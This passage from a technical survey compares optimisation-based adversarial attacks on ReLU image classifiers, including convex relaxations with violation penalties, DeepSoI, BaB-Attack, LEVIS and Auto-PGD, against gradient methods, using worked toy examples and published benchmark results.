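A linear-program walk gains little from each program when the regions are small. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) solves a sequence of convex programs that are not confined to a region and need no binary variables for the neurons. It writes the network's output as G − H, where G and H are both convex. Each round replaces H with its tangent plane at the current input and minimises the resulting function. A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so this function is a convex upper bound on G − H over the whole input space. The bound is exact at the current input, so the network's output at the bound's minimiser is no higher than at the current input.

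For the three-neuron network, G is 2 + 3h₂ and H is h₁ + h₃. At (0, 0), neuron 1 is on and neuron 3 is off, so the first program is

minimise 2 + 3·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − (x₁ + x₂ + 0.5)

The program's solution over the box is (0.5, 1), where it predicts a margin of 0 but the network's actual margin is −0.5. This point is the global minimum, and the region-by-region procedure solved two programs to reach it.

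For deeper networks, Sreekumar and colleagues need one continuous variable and two inequalities per hidden neuron. But G and H can both grow quickly with depth, because their coefficients multiply the absolute values of the weights from layer to layer. The upper bound may then be far too high at inputs away from the current one, which would shorten the steps. In their tests on surrogate problems, the method outperformed projected gradient descent on most network architectures and found good solutions where exact formulations failed. They did not attack classifiers, but they cite 2024 work by Awasthi and colleagues that minimised adversarial margins with the same kind of decomposition.

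### Attack algorithms as a source of ascent directions

Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, use attacks on networks to solve optimisation problems. They maximise g(f(x)), possibly under constraints, where f is the trained network and g is any differentiable function of its outputs. They don't need the network's weights, as long as the software can compute gradients.

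At the current input x, the gradient of g gives the direction in which the outputs should change. An attack algorithm then looks for a perturbation within a radius r that pushes the outputs in that direction. Bouchet and Vidal prove that every successful attack improves the objective if r is small enough and the attack's loss falls only when the outputs move in that direction. Existing attack software doesn't meet all the requirements. Most of it uses the cross-entropy loss, which can fall even when the outputs don't move in that direction, and may fail to find a successful attack when one exists.

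The algorithm therefore combines the attack with covering direct search, a method that uses only function values. If the attack improves the objective enough, the algorithm accepts the new point and attacks again. Otherwise, it tries inputs within a distance of 1 that are as far as possible from all earlier ones, and then a set of directions around the current point.

The convergence theorem assumes that the network is continuous, that g is differentiable, and that the feasible set is non-empty, closed and bounded, with no parts of lower dimension than the surrounding space. An attack with a fixed, positive budget satisfies these conditions. The sequence of best inputs then has at least one accumulation point, and every accumulation point is a local solution. This guarantee comes entirely from the covering step, not from the attacks. Each accepted attack raises the objective by at least a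 fixed amount, so only finitely many can be accepted. After the last one, the covering step runs in every round and gradually fills the neighbourhood with tried points.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the covering step is too slow to be practical for images. In d dimensions, it takes at least 2ᵈ tried points to ensure that every point in a ball of radius 1 is within 0.5 of one of them. For MNIST, that is 2⁷⁸⁴ points.

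In Bouchet and Vidal's experiments, on problems with 100, 64 and 2 variables, the hybrid of direct search and attacks did better overall than either alone. In the problem with 64 variables, about half of the first 350 attacks succeeded. The success rate then dropped sharply, and direct search made nearly all the remaining progress. The fast gradient sign method worked about as well as PGD and was six times faster in the problem with 100 variables. Bouchet and Vidal recommend methods that use the network's structure, such as the region walks, for a ReLU network with known weights, a linear objective and linear constraints. An ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack on a known classifier fits this description.

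## Penalising violated neurons over a convex relaxation

A region program searches only one linear region, because its sign constraints exclude all the others. The attacker can instead drop the sign constraints, relax every ReLU, and use the previous activation pattern only in the objective, to penalise outputs that a real ReLU wouldn't produce. Each program is then a true convex relaxation over the whole perturbation budget.

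### The triangle relaxation and a neuron's violation

For a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle relaxation allows any output h with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used this approximation in a verifier called Planet, and some papers call it the Planet relaxation. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), it is tighter than the one in Reluplex.

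The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. Relaxing each ReLU this way can still be loose for a whole network. Salman and colleagues tested the best relaxation of this kind in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. The smallest perturbations that PGD found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the lower bounds from the relaxation.

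A neuron's violation measures how far a relaxed solution is from the real ReLU:

min(h, h − z) = h − max(0, z)

The first term, h, is the error if the neuron should be off, and h − z is the error if it should be on. Inside the triangle, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so neither term can be negative. The violation is therefore zero exactly when h = 0 or h = z, which means h = max(0, z). The largest possible violation is −ul/(u − l), at z = 0. For neuron 1 of the three-neuron network, with l = −1.5 and u = 2.5, this maximum is 0.9375.

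The violation is the minimum of two linear functions of z and h, so it is concave. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so the total violation V of all neurons is concave. A concave function can have many local minima on a polyhedron, so the attacker works with linear approximations of V.

### Charging for the old pattern

Let w stand for all the variables in the relaxed program: the input and every neuron's z and h. Let M(w) be the margin computed from these variables, and choose a price λ > 0. The attacker wants to minimise

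F(w) = M(w) + λV(w)

At the original input, with the network's actual values for z and h, V is zero and F is the margin. Each round then has three steps:

1. For every neuron whose z is positive or zero in the current solution, charge λ(h − z). For every other neuron, charge λh.
2. Minimise M plus these charges over the relaxed network, the budget and the pixel limits. For an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget, this is a linear program.
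3. If the minimum is lower than F at the current solution, take the new solution and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Stable neurons need no penalty, since linear equations describe them exactly. The constraints are the same in every round, so a simplex solver can start from its previous solution.

From (0, 0) on the three-neuron network, neuron 1 is on and the other two are off. The first program therefore minimises

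2 − h₁ + 3h₂ − h₃ + λ(h₁ − z₁ + h₂ + h₃)

Its solution over the box depends on the price:

| Price λ | Input in the solution | Violation | Network's margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.1875, at neuron 1 | −0.5 |
| Between 1 and 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Above 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

With λ = 0, the program is the plain relaxation. A large enough λ makes every penalty zero, so h = 0 for neurons that were off and h = z for those that were on. Because h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, this restores the sign constraints, z ≤ 0 for the first group and z ≥ 0 for the second, and gives the region program. Values of λ between 1 and 2 work best here, because solving one program then reaches the global minimum with no violated neurons.

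A small penalty weight λ can also get the attack past a tie. On the *Reluplex* network, which returns its input, region programs starting at x = −1 got stuck at x = 0. With x between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the first program again leads to x = 0, but its solution has h₁ = 0.5, although the neuron's real output there is 0. The second program leads to x = 1, the best input. With λ above 1, the attack still gets stuck at 0 if it treats both tied neurons as on or both as off.

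### Why F never increases and the procedure stops

Let L(w) be the objective of the program built from the current solution wᵏ, and let wᵏ⁺¹ be its solution. Then

F(wᵏ⁺¹) ≤ L(wᵏ⁺¹) ≤ L(wᵏ) = F(wᵏ)

The first inequality holds because, for each neuron, L includes one of the two terms and F includes the smaller one. The second holds because wᵏ⁺¹ minimises L and wᵏ is also feasible. The final equality holds because the attacker chose the smaller term at wᵏ for every neuron.

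The minimum of L depends only on the pattern. The procedure continues only if this minimum is below F(wᵏ), and F(wᵏ) is itself at most the previous program's minimum, so no pattern can recur, as with region programs. With K unstable neurons, the procedure stops after at most 2ᴷ programs. The much lower limit for region programs with a fixed rule for ties doesn't apply here, because neurons can switch in both directions.

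Mangasarian (1997), in *Solution of General Linear Complementarity Problems via Nondifferentiable Concave Minimization*, proved more generally that repeatedly linearising a concave function on a polyhedron and moving to the linearisation's minimiser ends after finitely many steps, at a point satisfying a first-order condition for a minimum. In the attack, no feasible point has a lower value of L than the stopping point. If no neuron is tied there, F and L are equal nearby, so the stopping point is a local minimum of F. If there are ties, a different choice of charges might lead to a better solution.

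This kind of procedure can be very fast. In *Linear Complementarity as Absolute Value Equation Solution*, Mangasarian solved 500 random solvable matrix problems with 10 to 1,000 variables, using at most two linear programs for each. Because the problems were random, the result is weak evidence of how the procedure would perform on trained networks.

The procedure can stop with violations left. In the example with λ = 0.5, the second program returns the same solution as the first, with F = −0.59375 and h₁ still 0.1875 too high.

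If the penalty weight λ is large enough, the global minimum of F has no violation. For an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget, the feasible set is a polytope, so the concave function F has a minimum at one of its finitely many corners. Let v be the smallest positive violation at any corner. If λv exceeds the difference between the true minimum margin and the relaxed minimum, F is above the true minimum at every corner with a violation. F equals the true minimum at the best real input, so the corner that minimises F has no violation and is also a real input.

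The procedure may not find the global minimum, and a large penalty weight λ also shortens its steps. An attacker could start with a small λ and raise it gradually, but the proof that F never increases holds only while λ is fixed.

The proof also requires the attacker to take the pattern from the relaxed solution. In a network with one hidden layer, a forward pass gives the same pattern because z depends only on the input. In deeper layers, relaxed outputs from earlier layers can change the sign of z. If the pattern comes from a forward pass, the penalty may then use the larger of the two terms, and F can rise.

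### From a relaxed solution to a real input

A fixed-budget attack can use a solution even if it has violations. The program enforces the budget and the pixel limits exactly on the input, so every solution contains a permitted input, and a forward pass gives its actual margin. With λ = 0.5, the program's margin at (0.5, 1) is −0.6875 and the network's is −0.5, so the input is adversarial despite the violation. The actual margin can rise from one round to the next even though F doesn't rise, so the attacker should keep the best input found so far.

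Verifiers use the same check. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) looks for adversarial inputs by running the network on the input that attains the relaxed lower bound. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the Planet verifier could not stop early this way.

In a minimum-norm attack, the condition that the margin be at most zero applies to the relaxed scores, so the network's own margin may still be positive. On the three-neuron network, the plain relaxation has a solution at (1/3, 1/3), an ℓ∞ distance of 0.333 from the original input. The network's margin there is 0.833, so the input fails as an attack, although its distance is a valid lower bound on the true minimum of 0.75. The attacker can avoid this failure by solving a series of fixed-budget problems with shrinking budgets.

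### DeepSoI

*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) minimises the same sum of violations, V, using the DeepSoI method. This method treats the attack as a yes/no question, with the budget and the margin condition as constraints and V as the only objective. If V reaches zero, the solution is a real adversarial input.

Reluplex, an earlier verifier, adjusts the relaxed solution to satisfy the violated ReLUs, but doing so can break the linear constraints, so Reluplex may cycle. The verifier PeregriNN also guides its solver with a penalty, but that penalty only approximates the violations, and minimising it may not give a real input.

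DeepSoI works as follows:

1. Solve the relaxation. If it has no solution, no adversarial input exists within the budget. If the solution has no violations, it is a real adversarial input.
2. Otherwise, choose h or h − z for each neuron according to the solution, and minimise the sum of these terms. Call the minimum c.
3. Pick a neuron at random, switch its term, and solve again to get a new minimum c′.
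4. Accept the switch if c′ is lower than c. If it isn't, accept it with probability exp(−β(c′ − c)).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the minimum is zero or the number of rejected switches reaches a limit T.

Wu and colleagues use β = 10 and T = 2, so the search accepts an increase of 0.1 with 37% probability and an increase of 0.5 with less than 1% probability. Accepting some increases lets it leave local minima, where the deterministic version would stop. The probability of trying every pattern tends to one as the number of steps grows, but there is no guarantee on how quickly it does so.

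The published pseudocode checks only whether the minimum is zero. It could miss an adversarial input whose activation pattern differs from the one the penalties are based on, because the penalties can be positive even when the actual violation is zero. Checking each solution's violations would catch such cases.

DeepSoI runs inside a complete verifier, one that always reaches an answer given enough time. When the random search fails, the verifier splits the problem in two, with one neuron fixed on in one subproblem and off in the other, and runs DeepSoI on both. It chooses the neuron whose switches have recently changed c the most. Near the top of the search tree, it uses a fixed order instead because it has too little information about the neurons.

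Wu and colleagues tested the method on 990 problems from 11 networks, with one processor thread and one hour per problem. The networks classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or traffic signs, or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The table gives the number of problems solved, in total and for three of the networks. ERAN is a verifier that combines bound propagation with the Gurobi solver.

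| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Search without V | MIP solver | ERAN | DeepSoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 512 | 90 | 47 | 77 | 76 | 70 |
| Taxiway, four layers | 2,048 | 90 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers | 5,196 | 90 | 21 | 30 | 31 | 51 |
| All 11 networks | | 990 | 463 | 673 | 663 | 730 |

The search without V also used a different rule for choosing neurons. DeepSoI still solved 711 problems with that rule, so most of the gain came from minimising the violations. The MIP solver and ERAN remained ahead on the small MNIST network.

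Much of the advantage was on problems with a counterexample, which are the ones that matter to an attacker. Running two DeepSoI configurations in parallel solved significantly more of these problems than running ERAN with two threads. The two performed similarly on problems without a counterexample. In another test, on 360 problems, raising T from 1 to 6 increased the number of counterexamples found from 192 to 207.

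Wu and colleagues also tried to improve on AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of attacks that need no tuning. For each of three MNIST networks, they took the first 40 correctly classified test images and used AutoAttack to find a small ℓ∞ perturbation of each image. They then lowered the allowed perturbation size in steps of 2% and ran their verifier until it proved that no adversarial input was left or reached a 30-minute limit. This gave a smaller perturbation in 53.3% of the 120 cases. The average reduction was 26.3% and the largest was 58%.

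These networks have only 512 to 1,536 ReLUs, so the result doesn't show that AutoAttack's perturbations are this far from optimal on larger networks. The improvements also came from the complete verifier, including its branching. Wu and colleagues leave using DeepSoI as a stand-alone attack to future work.

### A branch-and-bound attack for the hardest images

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, designed for images on which both gradient-based attacks and verifiers fail. It also searches over activation patterns, but uses relaxations to decide which partial patterns to spend more time on.

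Like a mixed-integer solver, the attack fixes some neurons in each branch of its search tree, relaxes the others, and discards the branch if the lower bound on the margin is positive. Verifiers usually split the branch with the worst bound first, which makes the tree wide and shallow, but an attacker needs to reach deep branches, where most neurons are fixed.

BaB-Attack therefore uses beam search, which keeps only a limited number of branches. In each round, it splits every kept branch into 256 by fixing eight more neurons in every combination. The α,β-CROWN verifier computes the new bounds on a graphics processor. BaB-Attack then draws the branches for the next round at random, favouring those with lower bounds, and passes promising ones to a mixed-integer solver.

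BaB-Attack speeds up both directions of its search with a pool of near misses, which are inputs with a small positive margin. These initially come from a version of PGD with varied starting points. When BaB-Attack searches down from the top of the tree, it also fixes the neurons whose states are the same for all inputs in the pool.

A second search starts at the bottom of the tree, from the pattern of one near miss. It frees the neurons whose states differ across the pool, keeps the others fixed, and solves the small mixed-integer program that remains. Perakis and Tsiourvas's local search is similar but frees the tied neurons instead.

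For the evaluation, Zhang and colleagues first ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, on all 10,000 test images for each network. An image counted as hard if all three attacks failed and α,β-CROWN couldn't prove it robust. The table shows how many hard images each method attacked successfully. The last column gives the best result from any one of six further attacks, including AutoAttack with stronger settings.

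| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Hard images | BaB-Attack | MIP solver | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 32 | 20 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 26 | 9 | 1 |

BaB-Attack's successful searches took 36 to 167 seconds on average, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the MIP solver. Both had a limit of one hour per image. The six other attacks took at most about 12 seconds per image.

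BaB-Attack found adversarial inputs for 88 of the 3,200 hard images, just under 3%. The first three attacks had already succeeded on 13,430 images across the same six networks. BaB-Attack's largest reduction in the upper bound on robust accuracy was 0.32 percentage points, on network B. It can find inputs that gradient-based attacks miss, but it left nearly all the hard images undecided. All six networks are small, with two convolutional layers, and Zhang and colleagues say the attack isn't meant for large vision models.

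In separate tests of the components on network B, beam search alone succeeded on 6 images, and adding the neurons fixed from the pool raised the number to 10. Beam search combined with the search from near misses succeeded on 31, one fewer than the full attack. Most of the gain therefore came from starting with the pattern of a good input and changing part of it, as the region-based methods do. The attack is now part of the α,β-CROWN tool, according to Zhang's slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*.

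Later work also changed the order in which the verifier itself searches the tree. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABONN, a verifier that scores each branch by its depth and by how negative its relaxed bound is. ABONN mostly follows the highest scores but sometimes visits branches it has explored less, as game-playing programs do in their tree searches. It runs the network on each relaxed solution and stops at the first real counterexample.

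On three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems within 1,000 seconds each. α,β-CROWN solved 110, and a search that visited branches in order of depth solved 76. On two MNIST networks, the order made little difference. ABONN solved 149 problems and the depth-ordered search solved 154. The tests ran on an eight-core server, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for graphics processors.

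### Complementarity constraints for nonlinear solvers

Another way to avoid binary variables is to give the exact ReLU conditions to a general nonlinear solver. Write p = h and q = h − z. The ReLU then becomes

z = p − q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq ≤ 0

This is called a complementarity constraint because at least one of p and q must be zero. The violation is min(p, q), the same quantity as before.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation to look for the nearest adversarial input. It relaxes the last condition to pq ≤ ε, with ε = 10⁻⁵, to help the solver converge. A neuron's violation can then be as large as √ε, about 0.003, so a forward pass is still necessary.

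The main weakness of this formulation is that the solver can stop at a spurious stationary point, which satisfies the solver's optimality conditions in the limit even though a permitted move would still improve the objective. Suppose the solver minimises −p − q for a single neuron, which amounts to maximising |z|. With pq ≤ ε, the point p = q = √ε satisfies the first-order conditions, since a small increase in p requires an equal decrease in q. As ε shrinks, this point approaches p = q = 0, where z = 0 and the neuron is tied. From there, increasing either p or q alone improves the objective.

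Chehade and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They fix the state of every neuron for which only one of p and q is zero in the nonlinear solution. They then use a mixed-integer program to set the states of the tied neurons, for which both are zero.

On networks with 894 neurons, the two stages together took 1.34 seconds per problem for MNIST and 5.96 seconds for CIFAR-10. A full mixed-integer program with tightened bounds took 10.48 and 17.47 seconds. The optimality gaps were 0.004 and 0.0009.

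The second stage is a restriction, so its solution is the global optimum only if the fixed neurons have the right states. This is acceptable for an attack, because a valid adversarial input is useful even if a closer one exists. But Chehade and colleagues use the distance to the input they find as the radius of a ball that is supposed to contain no adversarial inputs. If the second stage misses a closer adversarial input, the ball is too large and the guarantee fails.

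### The control-theory method applied to a ReLU

*Sequential Convex Relaxation for Convex Optimization with Bilinear Matrix Equalities*, Doelman and Verhaegen's paper on controller design, deals with constraints of the form APB = C, where P is a given matrix and A, B and C are unknown. The ReLU condition h(h − z) = 0 also has this form. For a ReLU network, A is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' outputs h, B is a diagonal matrix of the differences h − z, P is the identity matrix and C is zero. The other constraints of an ℓ∞ attack are linear, so they fit the method as well.

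Doelman and Verhaegen prove the same guarantee as in the ReLU version, and again the violation may not reach zero even if a solution without violations exists. In their controller example, they tried five starting points with several values of the weight λ. No run satisfied the equation with λ = 5, but all did with λ = 9.

The version with this guarantee is poorly suited to ReLU networks. When P is the identity, each round first holds B fixed and then A. With q = h − z fixed at its previous value qₖ, and the previous output written as hₖ, the charge for one neuron works out to

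λ√((1 + h·qₖ)² + (h − hₖ)²)

This penalises the product h·qₖ and any change in the neuron's output. A neuron that was on without a violation has qₖ = 0, so it must stay on. In the other half of the round, every h is fixed, so the class scores can't change.

Doelman and Verhaegen also describe a simpler version that optimises A and B together. It often converged in their experiments, sometimes faster than the first version, but they have no proof that it always converges. Their 2017 paper, *Sequential Convex Relaxation for Robust Static Output Feedback Structured Control*, applies the approach to controllers for uncertain systems.

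## How the region-based attacks compare with gradient-based ones

A PGD step and a region program both minimise the affine margin of the current linear region. The region program keeps the sign constraints, while PGD replaces them with a limit on how far each pixel may move in one step.

### The sign step as a linear program

In a fixed-budget ℓ∞ attack, let xᵏ be the current input and g the gradient of the margin there. On a ReLU network, g is the row V_c − V_t of the region's affine map. Drop the sign constraints and let each pixel change by at most η per round. The program becomes

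minimise gᵀx′

subject to, for every pixel j,

|x′ⱼ − xᵏⱼ| ≤ η

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1

No constraint links two pixels, so the attacker can choose each one separately. If gⱼ is positive, the pixel takes its lowest permitted value, and if gⱼ is negative, its highest. The solution is therefore

x′ = clip(xᵏ − η·sign(g))

where clip moves each pixel to the nearest value within the budget and the valid range. This is exactly PGD's update for the ℓ∞ norm, with the margin as the loss. (If gⱼ is zero, every permitted value is optimal, and PGD leaves the pixel alone.) With the sign constraints in place there is no such formula, because each neuron's pre-activation depends on many pixels at once.

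PGD usually follows the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin. Let pₜ be the probability that the network gives class t, and gₜ the gradient of the margin against that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇J = −Σ pₜgₜ, summed over all competing classes t

With two classes, the loss gradient is a negative multiple of g, so raising the loss gives the same sign step as lowering the margin. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes the gradients of all the margins, so the step may not be the best one for any single class.

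For the ℓ2 norm, PGD moves along g/‖g‖₂ instead of sign(g), as in the update rule in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026). This step also solves the program without sign constraints, but only while the budget and pixel limits don't restrict it. Once the step leaves the budget, projecting it back generally gives a different point from the program's solution.

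DeepFool is the minimum-norm counterpart. It looks for the smallest step from xᵏ that brings the linearised margin m to zero:

minimise ‖x′ − xᵏ‖₂ subject to m + gᵀ(x′ − xᵏ) ≤ 0

A step of a given length lowers the linearised margin most when it points directly against g, so the solution is

x′ = xᵏ − (m/‖g‖₂²)·g

For the ℓ∞ norm, the step is (m/‖g‖₁)·sign(g) instead. With several competing classes, DeepFool uses the one whose linearised boundary is closest.

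The minimum-norm region program adds sign constraints to this and measures distance from the original input x instead of from xᵏ. On the three-neuron network, DeepFool's first step goes from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.75), where the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −2). The second step goes to (0.625, 0.875), exactly on the class boundary. This point's ℓ2 distance from the original input is 1.075, compared with 0.901 for the region program that started from (0.5, 1) and 0.894 for the true minimum.

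### PGD on the three-neuron network

The table shows PGD on the same network with a step of 0.4 and the margin as the loss.

| Step | Input | Neurons that are on | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.4, 1) | 1, 3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | (0.8, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | (0.4, 1) | 1, 3 | −0.4 |

PGD finds an adversarial input at step 3, but then alternates between the last two points. The best input, (0.5, 1), lies between them, on the boundary where neuron 2 switches. The gradient points towards this boundary from both sides, and each step of 0.4 overshoots it. The region programs stop at the boundary and reach the true minimum margin of −0.5.

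This can decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the constant in the correct class's score is 2.45 instead of 2. All margins rise by 0.45, so PGD with a step of 0.4 never gets the margin below 0.05 and misses the adversarial input. The two region programs still end at (0.5, 1), where the margin is −0.05. PGD with a smaller step would also find this input. The sign constraints matter here because they set the step length automatically, but a gradient attack with a good rule for shortening its steps can achieve the same result.

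### Counting forward and backward passes

A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a step of the ℓ2 solver that Croce and colleagues built in 2019 takes about the same. The solver runs for up to 500 steps per region, and the attack visits up to 500 regions from each starting point. This adds up to about 250,000 pairs of passes per starting point at most, or 1.25 million for the five starting points used on MNIST. PGD with 10,000 restarts of 40 steps takes 400,000 pairs.

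These figures are rough estimates that ignore early stopping. The region solver can abandon a region early, and PGD can stop working on an image once an attack succeeds. The estimates also leave out the passes that the region solver uses to scale its constraints and choose a step length.

On the CIFAR-10 network for which Croce and colleagues measured running times, the attack used three starting points with 400 regions each, or up to 600,000 pairs. By this count it should take one and a half times as long as PGD, but it took 150 hours for 500 images, while PGD took 18. Part of the difference may be that PGD succeeded early, since the network had no adversarial training and was easy to attack.

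However, PGD's 18 hours cover only one perturbation size. The region attack finds a distance for each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every size. Repeating PGD for all five sizes in the paper would take about 90 hours. DeepFool, the weakest of the attacks, took less than a minute.

### When gradients mislead

The cross-entropy loss can saturate. Multiplying both scores of the three-neuron network by 100 leaves every classification the same but raises the margin at (0, 0) to 150, so the wrong class gets a probability of e^(−150), or about 10⁻⁶⁵. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD doesn't move. A region program avoids this problem because it minimises the margin itself, which the multiplication only rescales. PGD also avoids it if it uses the margin as its loss.

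Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Nearly all entries of the loss gradient were zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack much stronger. Rounding can also weaken an attack before the gradient vanishes completely. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) cites earlier work that identified relative errors in floating-point gradients as a fundamental reason why gradient-based attacks overestimate robustness.

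An attack can have a high loss without being close to success. *SDM* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) compares two perturbed versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the strongest competitor 20%, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 35% and the competitor 57%, so the attack succeeds although the loss is only 1.057. PGD's objective ranks the first version higher because it only measures how far the correct class's probability has fallen, and the lost probability may be spread over many other classes. On one adversarially trained network, PGD failed on 190 images that the Carlini–Wagner attack broke. An attack that minimises the margin for each competing class avoids this problem.

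Kinks cause a different problem, which also affects the margin. Yu and Gao (2024) point out in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* that the gradient describes only the current region. Regions in a deep network are typically small, so even a short step can end where the gradient is very different. Ties add to the problem. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example, most software treats neurons 2 and 3 as off, so PGD raises both coordinates equally. This leaves the margin at 0.5, whereas raising only x₂ would lower it.

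A defence can exploit these weaknesses, deliberately or by accident, through gradient masking, where a network's gradients are zero or misleading although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), researchers found that many proposed defences had relied on masking, and stronger attacks then broke them. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network that only the region attack exposed in the 2019 comparison masks its gradients by accident, because its threshold neurons give an ℓ2 attacker no useful gradient.

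### Better losses and step sizes in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid these failures without tuning. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step size.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and can halve it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After halving, it restarts from the best input so far. Each update also includes a momentum term that carries over part of the previous update.

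This halving rule fixes the failure on the three-neuron network with the constant 2.45. The best input found with a step of 0.4 is (0.4, 1), with a margin of 0.05. If we ignore momentum, steps of 0.2 lead from there to (0.6, 1) and back, with no improvement. Halving the step again to 0.1 leads to (0.5, 1), where the margin is −0.05 and the attack succeeds.

The first version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The second uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, where "logits" are the class scores. Its untargeted form is

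DLR = −(f_c − the highest other score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score)

The numerator is the margin against the strongest competing class. Because the denominator is a difference of scores, multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change the loss, so scaling a network's outputs can't mask its gradients. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and tries nine competing classes.

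Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with several versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the PGD version that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss made more difference than the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the average by more than four points, while automatic step sizes lowered it by one to two points. Part of the region programs' apparent advantage over ordinary PGD may therefore come from the margin loss, which gradient attacks can also use. For networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

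The other two attacks in AutoAttack are Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches and needs no gradients, and FAB, which repeatedly linearises the network. FAB is the component most similar to the region-based methods, but like DeepFool it has no sign constraints. Croce and Hein had published the region attack, but did not include it in AutoAttack. They wanted an effective, general ensemble that did not need too much computation.

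In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. The difference was more than ten points for 13 networks.

### Later attacks with fewer passes

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, present an attack that needs far fewer passes. The Constraint Relaxation attack relaxes the perturbation budget, not the ReLUs, to escape local optima at the edge of the budget. It uses the margin loss and works in intervals of 30 sign steps. During the first third of each interval, pixels may exceed the budget by a set allowance, which starts at half of ε and halves with each new interval. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the input to the true budget and checks whether the network misclassifies it.

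This attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust networks. The differences were small, typically 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. For the most robust CIFAR-10 network, for example, the accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%. On one network, the new attack broke 18 images on which AutoAttack had failed. When Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on these images with 100 random seeds, it never succeeded on ten of them.

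Without the budget relaxation, the attack's results on six leading networks were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's, so most of the savings must come from the rest of the design. For example, after the first run, the attack retries only a sample of images whose margin was already close to zero.

The next table compares passes per image. The first two rows are upper estimates for an ℓ2 attack, and the last two are averages that Pan and colleagues measured for ℓ∞ attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 67.7% robust accuracy.

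| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Region solver from 2019, one starting point | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| PGD with 10,000 restarts | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| AutoAttack | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| Constraint Relaxation attack | 104 | 62 |

The norms and networks differ, and images that the attacks broke quickly lower the averages. But these factors can't entirely explain a difference of more than a thousandfold between the region solver and the Constraint Relaxation attack. Square Attack, run on its own, took about 3,900 forward passes per image, more than AutoAttack's other three components together, and it was the weakest of the four on this network.

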